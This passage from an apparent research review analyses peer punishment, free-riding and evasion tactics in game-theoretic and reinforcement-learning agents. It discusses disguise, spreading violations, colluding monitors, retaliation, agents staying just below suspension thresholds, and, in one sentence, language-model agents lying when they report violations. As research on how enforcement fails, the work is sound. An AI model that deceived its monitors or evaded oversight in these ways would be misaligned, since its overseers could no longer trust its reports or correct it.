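Under direct punishment, antisocial punishment was frequent at first, and defection remained common for about 350 episodes. From around episode 140, agents began to learn that punishing defectors benefited them, and they had many chances to practise. Eventually they punished only defectors, and cooperation rose quickly. But as defectors became rare, so did punishment, and the remaining defectors faced less pressure to cooperate. With partner choice, about a tenth of the population continued to defect.

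Outside punishers picked out defectors more accurately from the start, so cooperation rose sooner. However, some were still punishing cooperators at the end. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors disappeared before every agent had learned whom to punish. Exploration may have contributed, because the punishing network's exploration rate never went below 20 per cent. But that can't be the whole explanation, since direct punishers had the same rate and stopped punishing cooperators. When agents could punish in both ways, the persistent errors did more harm because agents had twice as many opportunities to make them.

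Partner choice had mixed effects. Agents in all conditions learned to pick cooperators almost every time. Under direct punishment, they also learned to favour partners that punished defectors, which raised cooperation. Without partner choice, cooperation under direct punishment fluctuated slightly after about 750 episodes, as free-riding increased and punishment followed. Under third-party punishment, partner choice slowed learning a little. Giving the punishing network access to reputations caused defection to take over under both arrangements.

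These agents had few ways to evade punishment. Punishment immediately followed each round, punishers always knew what the players had done, and reputations were accurate. Under direct punishment, the playing network saw only each player's last move, so an agent could not learn to defect against partners that had failed to punish it. Dasgupta and Musolesi show that subsidised punishment can teach learners to cooperate, but they do not test whether the resulting punishers would withstand an agent that looked for ways to evade them.

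### Why a learner may miss an exploit

Q-learners usually explore by making occasional random moves. In Anastassacos and Musolesi's experiments, the share of random moves started at 100 per cent and fell to 10 per cent. In the five-agent example, which has eleven contribution levels, a learner at that final rate would try any particular unfamiliar level about once in 110 rounds. If an exploit required three such contributions in a row, random moves alone would produce it about once in 1.3 million attempts.

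Completely random play would produce the same sequence once in 1,331 attempts, but it can make a good exploit look bad. Take the punishers with a five-round memory, whose total fine for d violations is 2d². An isolated violation nets 2, but it raises the fine for any further violation in the next four rounds. If the learner withholds with probability p in each of those rounds, the extra fines average

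24p(1 + p)

For a learner that still withholds half the time, this comes to 18, so the original violation appears to lose 16 overall. It appears to bring a net gain only when p is below about 8 per cent, and by then the learner seldom tries it. Q-learning can in theory avoid this mistake, because it values each action by assuming that the best available actions will follow. Methods that judge an action by what the learner actually did next, such as the one Lerer and Peysakhovich used in Coins, are more prone to it.

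Learners can miss better outcomes even when their encoding allows very few strategies. In another experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of learners that remembered only the previous round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The learners could use tit-for-tat and other strategies that maintain cooperation, and mutual cooperation would have earned both more. They reliably learned to cooperate only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that defecting was no longer advantageous.

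A short horizon can also hide an exploit. Most learners discount later rewards, multiplying them by a fixed factor for each round of delay. With the factor of 0.9 that Dasgupta and Musolesi used, a point earned 20 rounds from now is worth 0.12 of a point today, compared with 0.82 under Anastassacos and Musolesi's factor of 0.99. A learner with the lower factor has little reason to build up a good record just to commit one large violation much later.

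Discounting can also make a learner break a rule that it would do better to obey, so a violation doesn't prove that the rule can be exploited for profit. In the five-agent example, a fine of 6 from two punishers outweighs the 4 gained by withholding everything. But if the fine arrives four rounds late, a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at only 3.94, so it withholds and loses 2 points each time. With a factor of 0.99, the fine would have to arrive 41 rounds late before the learner withheld.

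Other exploits depend on information that the learner doesn't have. Against tit-for-tat, defecting in the last of 100 rounds would raise the score from 300 to 302. Anastassacos and Musolesi's learners could not see the round number or the length of the match, so they could not time this defection. Similarly, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), agents in most studies of Q-learning in public goods games base their decisions only on their own past actions. Such agents cannot learn to withhold contributions only when no punisher is nearby.

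### What a failed search proves

A trained learner's average score is a lower bound on what the best response can earn. If the learner earns more than it would by complying, the rule can be exploited, whichever algorithm the learner uses. If it earns no more, a better response may still exist. If Anastassacos and Musolesi had trained only ordinary Q-learning against Prober, the learner's 166.7 points might have been mistaken for the best possible result.

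A more direct test would train a group of punishers, freeze their strategies, and then train a new agent to earn as much as possible against them. Nobody appears to have published such a test for peer punishment in 2025 or 2026. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* notes that researchers have combined Q-learners with tit-for-tat players in one population. Tang and colleagues trained punishers that adapt.

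Some simulations include exploiters that the researchers programmed. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, added "threshold dancers", agents that stay just below the level of harm at which the system would suspend them. In that scenario, accepted interactions had an estimated 35 per cent chance of being harmful, compared with 30 per cent in a baseline with a different mix of agents. They acknowledge that the agents in their main experiments mostly follow scripts and cannot adapt to the rules. The result illustrates the effect of a known evasion but doesn't show whether a learner would discover it.

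If a rule is small enough, researchers can calculate the best response exactly instead of relying on a learner to find it. They can do this for the five-round memory, which has only 16 possible histories. In a larger game, they could start a learner with a known exploit and let it continue training. If it kept using the exploit and earned more than it would by complying, then earlier learners complied because their exploration failed to find the exploit.

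## How do free-riders avoid detection or retaliate?

Even a punishment rule with no profitable loopholes depends on punishers that see violations and are willing to give up some of their own payoff to fine violators. Free-riders can avoid detection by disguising themselves, spreading their violations over many partners or violating the norm when nobody is checking. They can also discourage punishment by punishing other agents, including those that punished them.

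### Paying for a disguise

Wang, Liu and Chen (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in the public goods game with individual disguise*, modelled a population with three strategies. Plain contributors never punish. Punishers contribute and also pay to fine every free-rider they recognise. Free-riders contribute nothing, and with probability q they pay γ for a disguise, which works with probability s. A free-rider therefore escapes detection with probability qs, and when it does, punishers don't pay to fine it.

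Let z be the share of punishers in a large population, α the fine from each of them and c the contribution. With groups of N and a multiplier of r, contributing earns more than free-riding when

(1 − qs) · α(N − 1)z + qγ > c(1 − r/N)

This is the deterrence condition with the cost of the disguise added to the expected fine. With the numbers from the five-agent example, it becomes 12(1 − qs)z + qγ > 4. More than a third of the population has to punish if nobody uses a disguise, and more than half if every free-rider uses one that costs 1 and works half the time. If the disguise works 80 per cent of the time at the same cost, punishment fails to deter free-riding even when everyone else is a punisher.

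In an infinite population, where chance plays no part, the outcome depends on how much free-riders spend on disguise. If free-riding is still advantageous when everyone else punishes, it takes over. If it isn't, but the disguise costs less than free-riders gain by withholding contributions, the population can settle on either free-riding or contributing, depending on how many punishers there are at the start. If the disguise costs more than that gain, free-riders die out even without punishers.

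That last result depends on free-riders that keep buying a disguise even when there are no punishers. An adaptive agent would compare the disguise's price with the fines it avoids, and without punishers it would withhold openly. If four punishers' fines total 12, an agent whose disguise works 80 per cent of the time pays 2.4 in fines on average. Withholding gains the agent 4 before fines and the disguise, so it is worthwhile only if the disguise costs less than 1.6. Heavier fines can restore deterrence if the disguise sometimes fails, but no fine deters an agent whose disguise always works and costs less than 4.

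In finite populations, Wang and colleagues found that free-riding prevailed most of the time when disguise reduced a free-rider's payoff only slightly, and contributing prevailed when the reduction was large. Punishers had no evolutionary advantage unless they also fined contributors that did not punish. If each fine takes 3 from the target and 1 from the punisher, and there are no free-riders, these punishers earn more than non-punishing contributors once they exceed a quarter of the population. The model does not let non-punishing contributors disguise their failure to punish.

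Free-riders may also protect each other. In Modeling Commons' *Conditional Defection in the Commons (Pay to escape)*, a simulation of agents harvesting a shared resource, greedy agents look for punishers nearby and pay to escape only when they find some. Together, these payments create interference that makes detection less accurate everywhere. According to Modeling Commons, this can let greed persist or dominate where punishment would otherwise promote cooperation. Escaping is then a kind of public good, so free-riders might be tempted to let others pay for it.

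*Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) models a Prisoner's Dilemma in which some agents cooperate only with those they take for cooperators, and some defectors give up part of their payoff to pass as cooperative. It reports that deceit can do better when defectors must give up more for it, and that better detection of open defectors does not necessarily favour cooperation. The second result may occur because catching open defectors removes the competitors of the disguised ones.

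### When each punisher sees too little

Free-riders may avoid detection without hiding their behaviour if no single punisher sees much of it. In *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents in a network modelled on peer-to-peer file sharing. One agent requests a service from another through a chain of intermediaries. If the provider fails to deliver, only the requester can punish it. The intermediaries remember the violation and can metapunish a requester that does not punish the provider.

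Each agent learned how often to violate the norm and how often to punish. The fine followed the same formula as in the earlier example with a five-round memory, but with a memory of 20 interactions, a basic unit of 1 and a gain of 3 per violation. In all 1,000 runs, agents ended up both violating and punishing often.

The formula explains why the fines were too low. If a requester's record includes the current offence and shows only violations by the offender, the requester imposes a fine of 1 for the first violation, 2 for the second and 3 for the third. Only the fourth fine exceeds the offender's gain from violating. Agents have so many possible partners that few requesters see the same offender violate four times. Metapunishment by the intermediaries still kept agents punishing, at a loss to themselves, even though the fines deterred hardly anyone.

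The network determined these free-riders' partners, so they did not plan to spread their violations. An agent that could choose its victims could spread its violations deliberately, by committing no more than two against each and avoiding the same intermediaries.

Mahmoud and colleagues then let the requester ask the intermediaries about the offender. The requester averaged their assessments, then averaged the result with its own. Violations fell sharply, while agents continued to punish. But an average can't exceed the most severe assessment that goes into it. If five agents have each seen one violation and nothing else, averaging gives a fine of 1, but pooling their records would give 5. The improvement probably came from a few well-connected agents, which are on many paths and so see many violations.

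The simulation also assumed that every agent tells the truth. Free-riders on the path would have a reason to lie, and language-model agents that report violations might too.

### When agents choose whether to watch

Intermediaries in that network see violations without effort. Where checking takes work, agents that can choose whether to do it need an incentive. In *Peers or police*, an experiment with people, DeAngelo and Gee (2020) found that contributions were similar under peer monitoring and monitoring by an organised group when either was imposed.

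Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, designed one for a website where agents post content. It works as follows:

1. An agent pays one token to submit a post.
2. Agents that are running low on tokens volunteer to check it, and the system picks one at random.
3. If the monitor finds a violation, the system discards the post and another randomly chosen agent pays the monitor a reward in tokens.

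The violator pays no fine, so it gains nothing by leaving and returning under a new name. If violations are accidents that happen with a known probability, the reward for finding one is the inverse of that probability. When one post in 20 breaks the norm, for example, a monitor earns 20 tokens for each violation it finds, or one token per check on average. In equilibrium, agents check every post and no violation gets through.

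Rewarding monitors for catching violations cannot eliminate deliberate violations. If monitors caught every violation, nobody would gain by violating the norm, so nobody would do it, and the monitors would earn no rewards. They would then stop checking, which would make violations profitable again. Alechina and colleagues use this argument to prove that no equilibrium has perfect enforcement.

Their solution is to tolerate a small rate of violations. Suppose an acceptable post is worth 1 to the agent that submits it, and a violation that gets through is worth κ, which is more than 1. The system checks each post with probability 1 − 1/κ. A violation then gets through with probability 1/κ, so submitting one is worth 1 on average, the same as submitting an acceptable post. If the designer tolerates violations in 1 per cent of posts, monitors earn 100 tokens for each violation they find. The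 system checks less often when the measured violation rate is below the tolerated rate and more often when it is above.

With κ = 2, the system checks half of all posts when violations are at the target rate and three quarters when they reach twice that rate. When violations fall to half the target, it stops checking, and every violation earns 2. An agent that tracks the published rate can therefore profit by violating the norm whenever violations are rare. The mechanism relies on agents doing this, because violations must return to the target rate for monitoring to stay worthwhile. The published simulations tested whether tokens stayed well distributed among agents that all followed the same rule for volunteering. They did not test whether agents that learn when to violate would settle at the target.

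A heavier penalty may not reduce violations when monitors decide for themselves how often to check. Suppose each check lowers a monitor's payoff by 0.5 and finding a violation raises it by 5. Monitors then break even when one agent in ten violates the norm. If the penalty rises, less checking is enough to deter violators, so monitors check less, but the equilibrium rate of violations stays at one in ten. To lower that rate, the designer has to reduce the payoff lost by checking or increase the reward for finding a violation.

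Free-riders can also become monitors and approve each other's violations. If 50 agents in a system of 1,000 form a coalition, a member's post has a 4.9 per cent chance of being checked by another member. If two monitors must agree, the chance that both are members is about 0.24 per cent.

Monitors in this design can prove what they find. For cases where violations are a matter of judgement, *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) proposes committees of monitors. A monitor pays a token if it disagrees with the majority, and earns a reward if it joins a majority in declaring a violation. If the others judge honestly, a monitor that always declares a violation without looking loses tokens on average. But approving everything is also an equilibrium, because no monitor gains by looking more closely when all the others approve everything. Alechina,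 Halpern and colleagues expect honest judgement to prevail because most agents want the norm upheld.

### Free-riders that punish others

A free-rider can profit by punishing other free-riders. In the five-agent example, withholding gains an agent 4, while a full contribution is worth 6 to each of the other agents. Suppose two agents free-ride and a single contributor fines each of them 3. Both still profit from withholding. If one of them also fines the other, the total fine of 6 makes the second agent contribute. The first has spent 1 and gained 6, and it can keep withholding.

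Free-riders who punish do not necessarily undermine cooperation, since they add to the pressure on other free-riders. *Punish, but not too hard* (2010) examined both free-riding and contributing punishers in a population where agents interact only with their neighbours. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010) reports that, in a related model with a multiplier of 3.5 and no mutation, the two types coexisted only when the cost of punishing was below 0.013. At higher costs, a large enough fine left only contributing punishers. Punishment by free-riders did not help in Mahmoud and colleagues' first simulation, where the fines were too small.

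Antisocial punishment, in which free-riders punish contributors, is harder to explain because it lowers the punisher's own payoff and discourages contributions the punisher benefits from. But it can spread if agents copy neighbours that earn more, since giving up 1 point to reduce a neighbour's payoff by 3 leaves the punisher 2 points better off relative to that neighbour.

Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, simulated agents on a grid, in overlapping groups of five. Each agent either contributed or free-rode, and either punished or did not. Punishing free-riders fined contributors. Both types of punisher faced the same costs and imposed the same fines. Agents copied their neighbours, usually those with higher payoffs.

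With a multiplier of 3.8, contributors could survive without punishment by forming clusters, and antisocial punishers did well only in a narrow range where punishing reduced their own payoff very little. With a multiplier of 3, clustering was not enough for contributors to survive. When the grid held only punishing contributors and antisocial punishers, the contributors died out regardless of how much each punishment took from the punisher or the punished.

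Adding free-riders that do not punish could reverse this result. Near contributors, they earn more than antisocial punishers because they avoid the cost of punishing. They form a thin layer around a cluster of punishing contributors and spread outwards into the antisocial punishers' territory. The contributors follow, since their fines are enough to defeat these free-riders. Once the antisocial punishers are gone, the contributors replace the remaining free-riders too.

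In a direct test, a small cluster with such a layer grew to fill the grid, while a much larger cluster without one shrank. Second-order free-riding usually weakens the punishment of free-riders, but here it weakened the punishment of contributors.

The reversal requires a moderate cost of punishing. If the cost is too high relative to the fine, both types of contributor die out. If it is too low, non-punishing free-riders save too little to displace antisocial punishers, which may then take over. At a moderate cost, the three remaining strategies (punishing contributors, non-punishing free-riders and antisocial punishers) can displace one another in a cycle. Raising the cost then benefits punishing contributors, even though they bear it, because it strengthens the non-punishing free-riders that they displace.

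The effect also depends on stable neighbours and a large population. Szolnoki and Perc did not find it when any agent could interact with any other. Even on a grid of 640,000 agents, contributors who punished free-riders barely survived the early rounds of one simulation before they spread.

### Retaliation

An agent that compares its own options has no reason to fine contributors in a single round. Over many rounds, it may gain by fining the contributors that punished it, if they then stop. Wolff, in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, modelled this in groups of three that play for an uncertain number of rounds. After each round of contributions, agents can punish, and those that were punished can strike back. The model has four strategies:

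- Punishers contribute and fine free-riders, but stop punishing for good once someone retaliates. After that, they behave like conditional contributors.
- Conditional contributors never punish, and contribute as long as at least one other member did so in the previous round.
- Reluctant contributors withhold until someone punishes them, and then behave like conditional contributors.
- Retaliators never contribute and always strike back.

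In Wolff's main example, contributing costs an agent 1 a round after its own return. Imposing a fine costs 0.5 and takes 1.5 from the target, as does retaliating. A lone retaliator facing two punishers loses 3 in fines and spends 1 to strike back at both, then free-rides unpunished on their contributions. Since free-riding saves it 1 a round, it comes out ahead if the group stays together for more than four rounds on average, which means a chance of another round above 75 per cent. Punishers resisted retaliators when that chance was 60 per cent, but not when it was 80 per cent.

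The tactic works because the punishers' rule makes them stop punishing after one act of retaliation but keep contributing despite a free-rider in the group. The retaliator would face new fines every round if they kept punishing, and would have nothing to exploit if they stopped contributing.

Cooperation sometimes survived the spread of retaliators. At the higher chance of another round, the population could settle into a mixture of conditional contributors and free-riders. Punishers eventually died out, but in some cases the population could not have reached this mixture without them. When mutation kept reintroducing every strategy at a rate of 1 per cent, agents contributed 60.4 per cent of the time in the first round and 52.9 per cent later. Without mutation, the figures were 50 and 37.5 per cent. At an intermediate chance of another round, rare mutations produced cycles of short periods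 of cooperation and longer periods of free-riding.

### How much each tactic requires

Evolving populations can acquire any of these tactics without foresight, provided that the model includes it as a strategy. For an agent that has to work out a tactic for itself, the requirements differ:

| Tactic | What the agent needs to know | How far ahead it has to look |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Whether punishers are nearby, and how often the disguise works | The current round |
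| Spreading violations | Who has seen its earlier violations | Until the next time it meets them |
| Violating when checks are rare | The current rate of checking | The current round |
| Punishing other free-riders | Who is withholding, and what fine would stop them | Until they start contributing |
| Punishing contributors | Who contributed | Not at all if success depends on relative payoffs |
| Retaliation | Who punished it, and whether they will stop | Several rounds |

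Retaliation is the hardest tactic to learn by trial and error. In the five-agent example, suppose four punishers each stop after one act of retaliation, which costs the free-rider 1. A free-rider that retaliates against all four loses 12 in fines and spends 4 on retaliation, then gains 4 a round, so it needs more than four rounds to come out ahead. If it retaliates against only two, the other two still fine it 6 a round, and it would do better to contribute. Withholding is better than contributing only after at least three punishers have stopped, and a learner that tries one target at a time may give up before then.

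Punishers could prevent retaliation by hiding their identity. Max Planck Society's *Punishment of egoistic behaviour is not rewarded* describes an experiment in which participants preferred to conceal that they had punished others, though apparently out of concern for their reputation. But concealment also makes metapunishment harder, because agents can no longer tell who failed to punish.

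## What happens when punishers and free-riders both adapt?

Punishers that adapt can fix a weakness that free-riders have found, but they can also learn that punishing doesn't benefit them and stop doing it. In several models where both sides adapt, punishers stop punishing before free-riders stop free-riding. In such cases, a punisher may do better if it cannot adapt at all.

### Axelrod's norms game

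In the norms game, which Robert Axelrod introduced in 1986, each agent has two evolving traits: boldness, its readiness to defect, and vengefulness, its readiness to punish. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, in *Norm Emergence*, describe a round as follows:

1. An agent gets several opportunities to defect, each with a random probability S that any other agent sees it.
2. The agent defects if its boldness exceeds S. It gains 3, and every other agent loses 1.
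3. Each agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. Punishing takes 9 from the defector and 2 from the punisher.

After several rounds, the traits of high-scoring agents spread and those of low-scoring agents disappear.

In a group of five, each of the other four players sees a defection with probability S. If their vengefulness is V, defecting earns 3 − 36SV on average, so it is profitable when S is below 1/(12V). The most profitable boldness is therefore about 0.17 when vengefulness is 0.5 and about 0.83 when it is 0.1.

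Axelrod reported that the norm collapsed. Vengeful agents first drive boldness down, but second-order free-riders, which leave punishment to others, then do better, and vengefulness falls until defecting is profitable again. Nothing in these payoffs pushes vengefulness back up, so the sequence does not repeat. When all five agents defect at every opportunity, each gains 3 from its own defection and loses 4 from the others', a net loss of 1.

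Axelrod's remedy was metapunishment, in which agents also punish those that spare a defector. In the group of five, three agents might see an agent spare a defector. If each sees this with probability S and then punishes the agent with probability V, taking 9 from its score, sparing the defector lowers that score by 27SV on average. Punishing the defector lowers it by 2, so punishing is worthwhile when SV is above about 0.074.

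This protection weakens as the norm succeeds, because the remaining defections are those that few agents see. With a boldness of 0.1, agents defect only when S is below 0.1, so S averages 0.05 for these defections, and an agent that spares a defector loses at most 1.35 on average. In a group of 20, however, 18 agents could metapunish, so the average loss is 8.1V, which is more than 2 once vengefulness (V) exceeds 0.25.

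Metapunishment also depends on how the game encodes strategies. A single number, vengefulness, governs both punishing and metapunishing, so an agent cannot do the first without the second. If the two had separate numbers, an agent could punish defectors to avoid being metapunished and leave metapunishing to others. Nobody in the game penalises agents who fail to metapunish, so free-riding would return, this time on metapunishment rather than punishment.

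Mahmoud and colleagues replaced evolution with learning. Their agents raised or lowered each trait by one seventh, depending on how much they gained or lost by defecting, punishing and sparing defectors. When every agent could interact with every other, or when all had the same number of neighbours, boldness ended low and vengefulness fairly high. Larger neighbourhoods produced more vengefulness, as the calculation for groups of five and 20 suggests.

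Mahmoud and colleagues then placed 1,000 agents in a network with five highly connected hubs, where most agents had between two and four neighbours. They ran each version 1,000 times. When agents learned only if their score was below average, boldness and vengefulness both stayed near the middle and no norm emerged. When every agent always learned, all runs ended with high boldness and low vengefulness. If an agent with two neighbours doesn't punish one of them, only the other can metapunish it, so most agents had little reason to punish.

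In another version, agents saw everything their neighbours did, and boldness and vengefulness both ended low. An agent with three neighbours that never miss a defection gains 3 by defecting but loses 27V on average, where V is the neighbours' vengefulness. The loss exceeds the gain once V is above 0.11, so reliable observation can deter defection even when agents seldom punish.

The hubs' vengefulness kept falling and rising in that version. A hub lost so much by punishing often that it became less vengeful, until metapunishment from its many neighbours made it more vengeful again. The losses from punishing and the penalty for not punishing drove this cycle, not new evasions by defectors. Mahmoud and colleagues eventually eliminated violations in this network by changing how agents adjusted their traits.

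### Five punishment regimes

Another evolutionary simulation compared the norms game's arrangement, in which anyone can punish anyone, with three restricted or subsidised forms of punishment and with no punishment. Its 50 agents had fixed positions and about five neighbours each, with packets of energy scattered among them. Agents burned energy at a rate that rose with the square of what they held, so the population wasted less when energy was spread evenly.

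Each agent has two evolving tolerances for differences in energy. If an agent has more energy than its poorest neighbour and the difference exceeds the first tolerance, it may give that neighbour 5 units, which uses up 1 more unit of its own. The chance of giving depends on the neighbour's reputation, which rises when the neighbour shares. If an agent has less energy than its richest neighbour and the difference exceeds the second tolerance, it uses 1 unit to take 5 away from that neighbour. Every 50 steps, the agent with the least energy receives a slightly altered copy of the tolerances of the agent with the most.

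The regimes differed in who could punish and who paid:

- Without punishment, agents could only share.
- Under unrestricted punishment, any agent could punish a richer neighbour at its own expense.
- Under legitimate punishment, it could do so only if its reputation was higher than the target's.
- Under zero-loss punishment, all agents split the cost and received equal shares of the fine.
- Under the hired gun regime, nine outside enforcers each punished the agent with the worst reputation in their area once every ten steps.

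The researchers ran each regime 100 times at three levels of energy supply. The table gives the average energy per agent over the last 10,000 of 30,000 steps.

| Regime | Low supply | Medium supply | High supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 138 | 204 | 270 |
| Unrestricted | 131 | 166 | 216 |
| Legitimate | 149 | 193 | 258 |
| Zero-loss | 154 | 199 | 263 |
| Hired gun | 149 | 199 | 266 |

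Unrestricted punishment came last at every level of energy supply. When energy was scarce, the other three forms of punishment did better than no punishment, but the differences among them were too small to rank them reliably. With a medium or high supply, agents had the most energy without punishment. At the medium supply, though, the lead over zero-loss punishment and the hired gun was only about 4.5, with a standard error of 2.8.

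More than half of the punishments under the unrestricted regime were antisocial. The share was almost the same under zero-loss punishment, which performed much better, so antisocial punishment alone does not explain the unrestricted regime's poor result. Zero-loss punishment seems to have limited the damage by making everyone share the cost and returning the fine to the population.

In longer runs of 100,000 steps, the number of punishments levelled off after about 25,000 steps under every regime. The researchers concluded that punishing must have benefited the punisher indirectly, or selection would have removed it. One benefit may have been relative, because selection copied whoever had the most energy, and a punisher lost 1 unit while its richest neighbour lost 5. Agents also had few ways to evade punishment. Under the three peer regimes, agents were targeted for being rich, so one that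 pretended to share but kept its energy would remain a target.

The researchers set those five regimes, and evolution could change only how readily agents used them. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* describes a public goods model in which the punishment formula evolves too. Agents inherit a contribution level, a contribution threshold below which they punish, a level of punishment and a degree of strictness. Higher cooperation went with stricter punishment when agents interacted only with neighbours, but with more lenient punishment when they met at random. Cooperation also evolved under random meeting only if each punishment was more effective than was needed among neighbours. These results are averages over 50 trials after a million generations, so they show where the traits tended to end up but could hide cycles within a trial.

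### Thieves and victims

In *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) ask when adapting is an advantage in a game where both sides can adapt. A thief repeatedly decides whether to steal from a victim, and the victim decides whether to retaliate. Stealing transfers an amount s to the thief. Retaliating reduces the victim's payoff by c and the thief's by p.

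Suppose s is 2, c is 1 and p is 3. The payoffs in each round are then:

| | Victim always retaliates | Victim never retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Thief always steals | Thief −1, victim −3 | Thief 2, victim −2 |
| Thief never steals | Both 0 | Both 0 |

When only one side can learn, it gives in to the side that can't. A thief that learns will stop stealing from a victim that always retaliates, and both then earn 0. If instead the victim learns and the thief always steals, the victim stops retaliating, because retaliation only adds 1 to its loss. From then on, the victim loses 2 a round and the thief gains 2.

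Morris and colleagues describe a tension between the benefits and risks of flexibility. Flexibility helps an agent that meets different kinds of opponent. For example, a thief that learns can rob victims that never retaliate and leave the others alone. But a rigid opponent can also train a flexible agent into behaviour that leaves the agent worse off.

Two pairings of thief and victim are stable. In the familiar one, thieves respond to punishment and victims always retaliate. In the other, thieves always steal and victims learn to tolerate it. If thieves never change, a victim that always retaliates earns −3 instead of −2, so rigid retaliation does not spread. If most thieves learn, a victim that cannot stop retaliating may avoid theft altogether.

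The outcome depends on who gives up first when two learners meet. Let g be the probability that it is the victim, and let x be the share of thieves that learn, while the rest always steal. Ignoring what happens before either side gives up, a victim that always retaliates earns −3(1 − x), and a victim that learns earns −2gx − 2(1 − x). Always retaliating is better if

x > 1 / (1 + 2g)

This requires a third of thieves to be learners if the victim always gives up first, and half if the victim does so half the time. If the victim gives up first only 10 per cent of the time (g = 0.1), it requires 83 per cent, because a learning victim usually outlasts a learning thief anyway. Rigidity is therefore most valuable to the side that would otherwise give up first.

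Victims are at a disadvantage in that contest because a thief is fined immediately after stealing, while the victim benefits from retaliating only later, once the thief has stopped. Suppose two learners start by choosing at random, so the thief steals half the time and the victim retaliates against half of the thefts. The thief gains 2 from each theft and loses an average of 1.5 in fines, so stealing looks profitable. The victim loses 1 in the same round each time it retaliates. Stealing would stop looking profitable only if the victim retaliated against more than two thirds of thefts. But if both agents judge their actions by these immediate results, the victim retaliates less and the thief steals more.

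Evolution could solve the victim's problem without removing its ability to learn. In *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014) simulated Q-learning agents whose reward functions evolved. The agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves. With the numbers used here, a victim that receives an internal reward of more than 1 for retaliating no longer experiences it as a loss, so it will keep retaliating even when thefts continue.

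Morris and colleagues combined an evolutionary analysis with reinforcement-learning simulations and an experiment on people. They concluded that learning dynamics determine which side stays flexible and which becomes rigid. The same payoffs can therefore favour rigid punishers with flexible free-riders, or the reverse, depending on how quickly each side learns from the other.

### Fixed punishment as commitment

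An adaptive agent can learn from a fixed rule exactly which acts go unpunished, but it can also learn that persistence won't make the punisher stop. Suppose a thief keeps stealing for ten rounds while the victim retaliates every time. The thief loses 10, and the victim loses 10 by retaliating. If the victim then gives up, the thief gains 2 a round and recovers its losses in five rounds. If the thief gives up instead, the victim saves 2 a round and recovers its retaliation losses just as fast. With these payoffs, the two have equal reason to hold out, so an agent that can't quit has the advantage.

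Committing to a rule protects the victim only against the thefts that the rule covers. If the victim retaliates against thefts of more than 1, a thief can take exactly 1 every round without being punished, just as a free-rider can contribute exactly the threshold amount in the public goods game. The victim could prevent this by changing its rule, but a thief that expects further changes may keep testing it. An ideal punisher would correct a bad threshold but never abandon a good one, so it would need to distinguish a flaw in its rule from an opponent's attempt to make it give up.

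Preferences may still commit a person or program to punishing, even if it could change its behaviour. *Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2002) models vengeance as part of an agent's utility that depends on its emotional state, and shows that this motive can make outcomes more efficient. MacGlashan and colleagues' evolved rewards have a similar effect, since a threat is easier to believe when carrying it out is rewarding in itself.

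Deterrence also requires the thief to learn that the victim is committed to punishing. In a long relationship, the thief can learn this by being punished, but a thief that meets a new victim each time has to rely on the victim's reputation. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* examines agents that can pay to observe recent acts of punishment. It suggests that costly punishment may have evolved to build such a reputation, and that responders who always reject unfair offers become known as tough bargainers.

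How much a thief must give up for information affects how many victims have to retaliate to deter it. Suppose a thief can give up 0.2 of its payoff to find out whether its next victim retaliates, and y is the share of victims that do. If the thief steals from everyone, it earns 2 − 3y. If it checks first and robs only those that don't retaliate, it earns 2(1 − y) − 0.2. Checking is the best choice when y is between 0.2 and 0.9.

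Within that range, thieves rob only victims that don't retaliate, so retaliators have an advantage and should spread. When y is above 0.9, so few victims are worth robbing that thieves neither steal nor pay for information. Retaliators then earn the same as everyone else, and their share can drift down. Once y falls below 0.9, thieves start paying for information again and retaliators regain their advantage. The population can stay near that level for a long time without either side developing anything new. When y is below 0.2, thieves rob everyone and retaliating only adds to a victim's losses, so retaliation has to be fairly common before reputation can support it.

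These arguments only partly apply to public goods games. A victim that deters a thief receives the whole benefit, but a punisher in a group shares it with others that didn't punish. In the five-agent example, two punishers are enough to deter a free-rider. Each gains 6 from the free-rider's contribution, so each would lose by stopping if the other could not deter the free-rider alone. With three punishers, any one can stop and the other two will still deter the free-rider, so being unable to stop is only a disadvantage.

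Group members can also deter free-riding without each punishing every time. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* reports a sample run in which agents in groups of five started with a 10 per cent chance of punishing a free-rider and evolved to about 20 per cent. At that rate, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one of the other four punishes. If each punisher fined a free-rider 3, the four would impose a total of only 2.4 on average, less than the 4 needed in the five-agent example. A modest rate of punishment therefore works only where the fine is large relative to the gain from free-riding.

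Adaptive strategies can also outperform rigid ones. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) tested an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which forms beliefs about other agents and reciprocates accordingly. In an evolutionary competition, it beat existing fixed-rule strategies and sustained cooperation across more environments and noise levels. It could also handle games in which no two interactions were the same, where a rule written for particular moves may not apply. Rigidity helps in the theft game because the opponent learns to give in, and an agent that can recognise such an opponent might get the same benefit without being rigid everywhere.

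### Enforcing the choice of learning algorithm

If being unable to learn can be an advantage, developers face a strategic choice between deploying a learner that adapts to its opponent and one that makes its opponent adapt. In a 2020 working draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché treat this choice as a game in itself.

Adaptation on both sides can be modelled with two games. In the base game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents act and receive rewards. In the learning game, two principals (the people or organisations that deploy the agents) each submit a learning algorithm. A principal's payoff is the long-run average reward that its algorithm earns. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither principal could earn more by submitting a different one.

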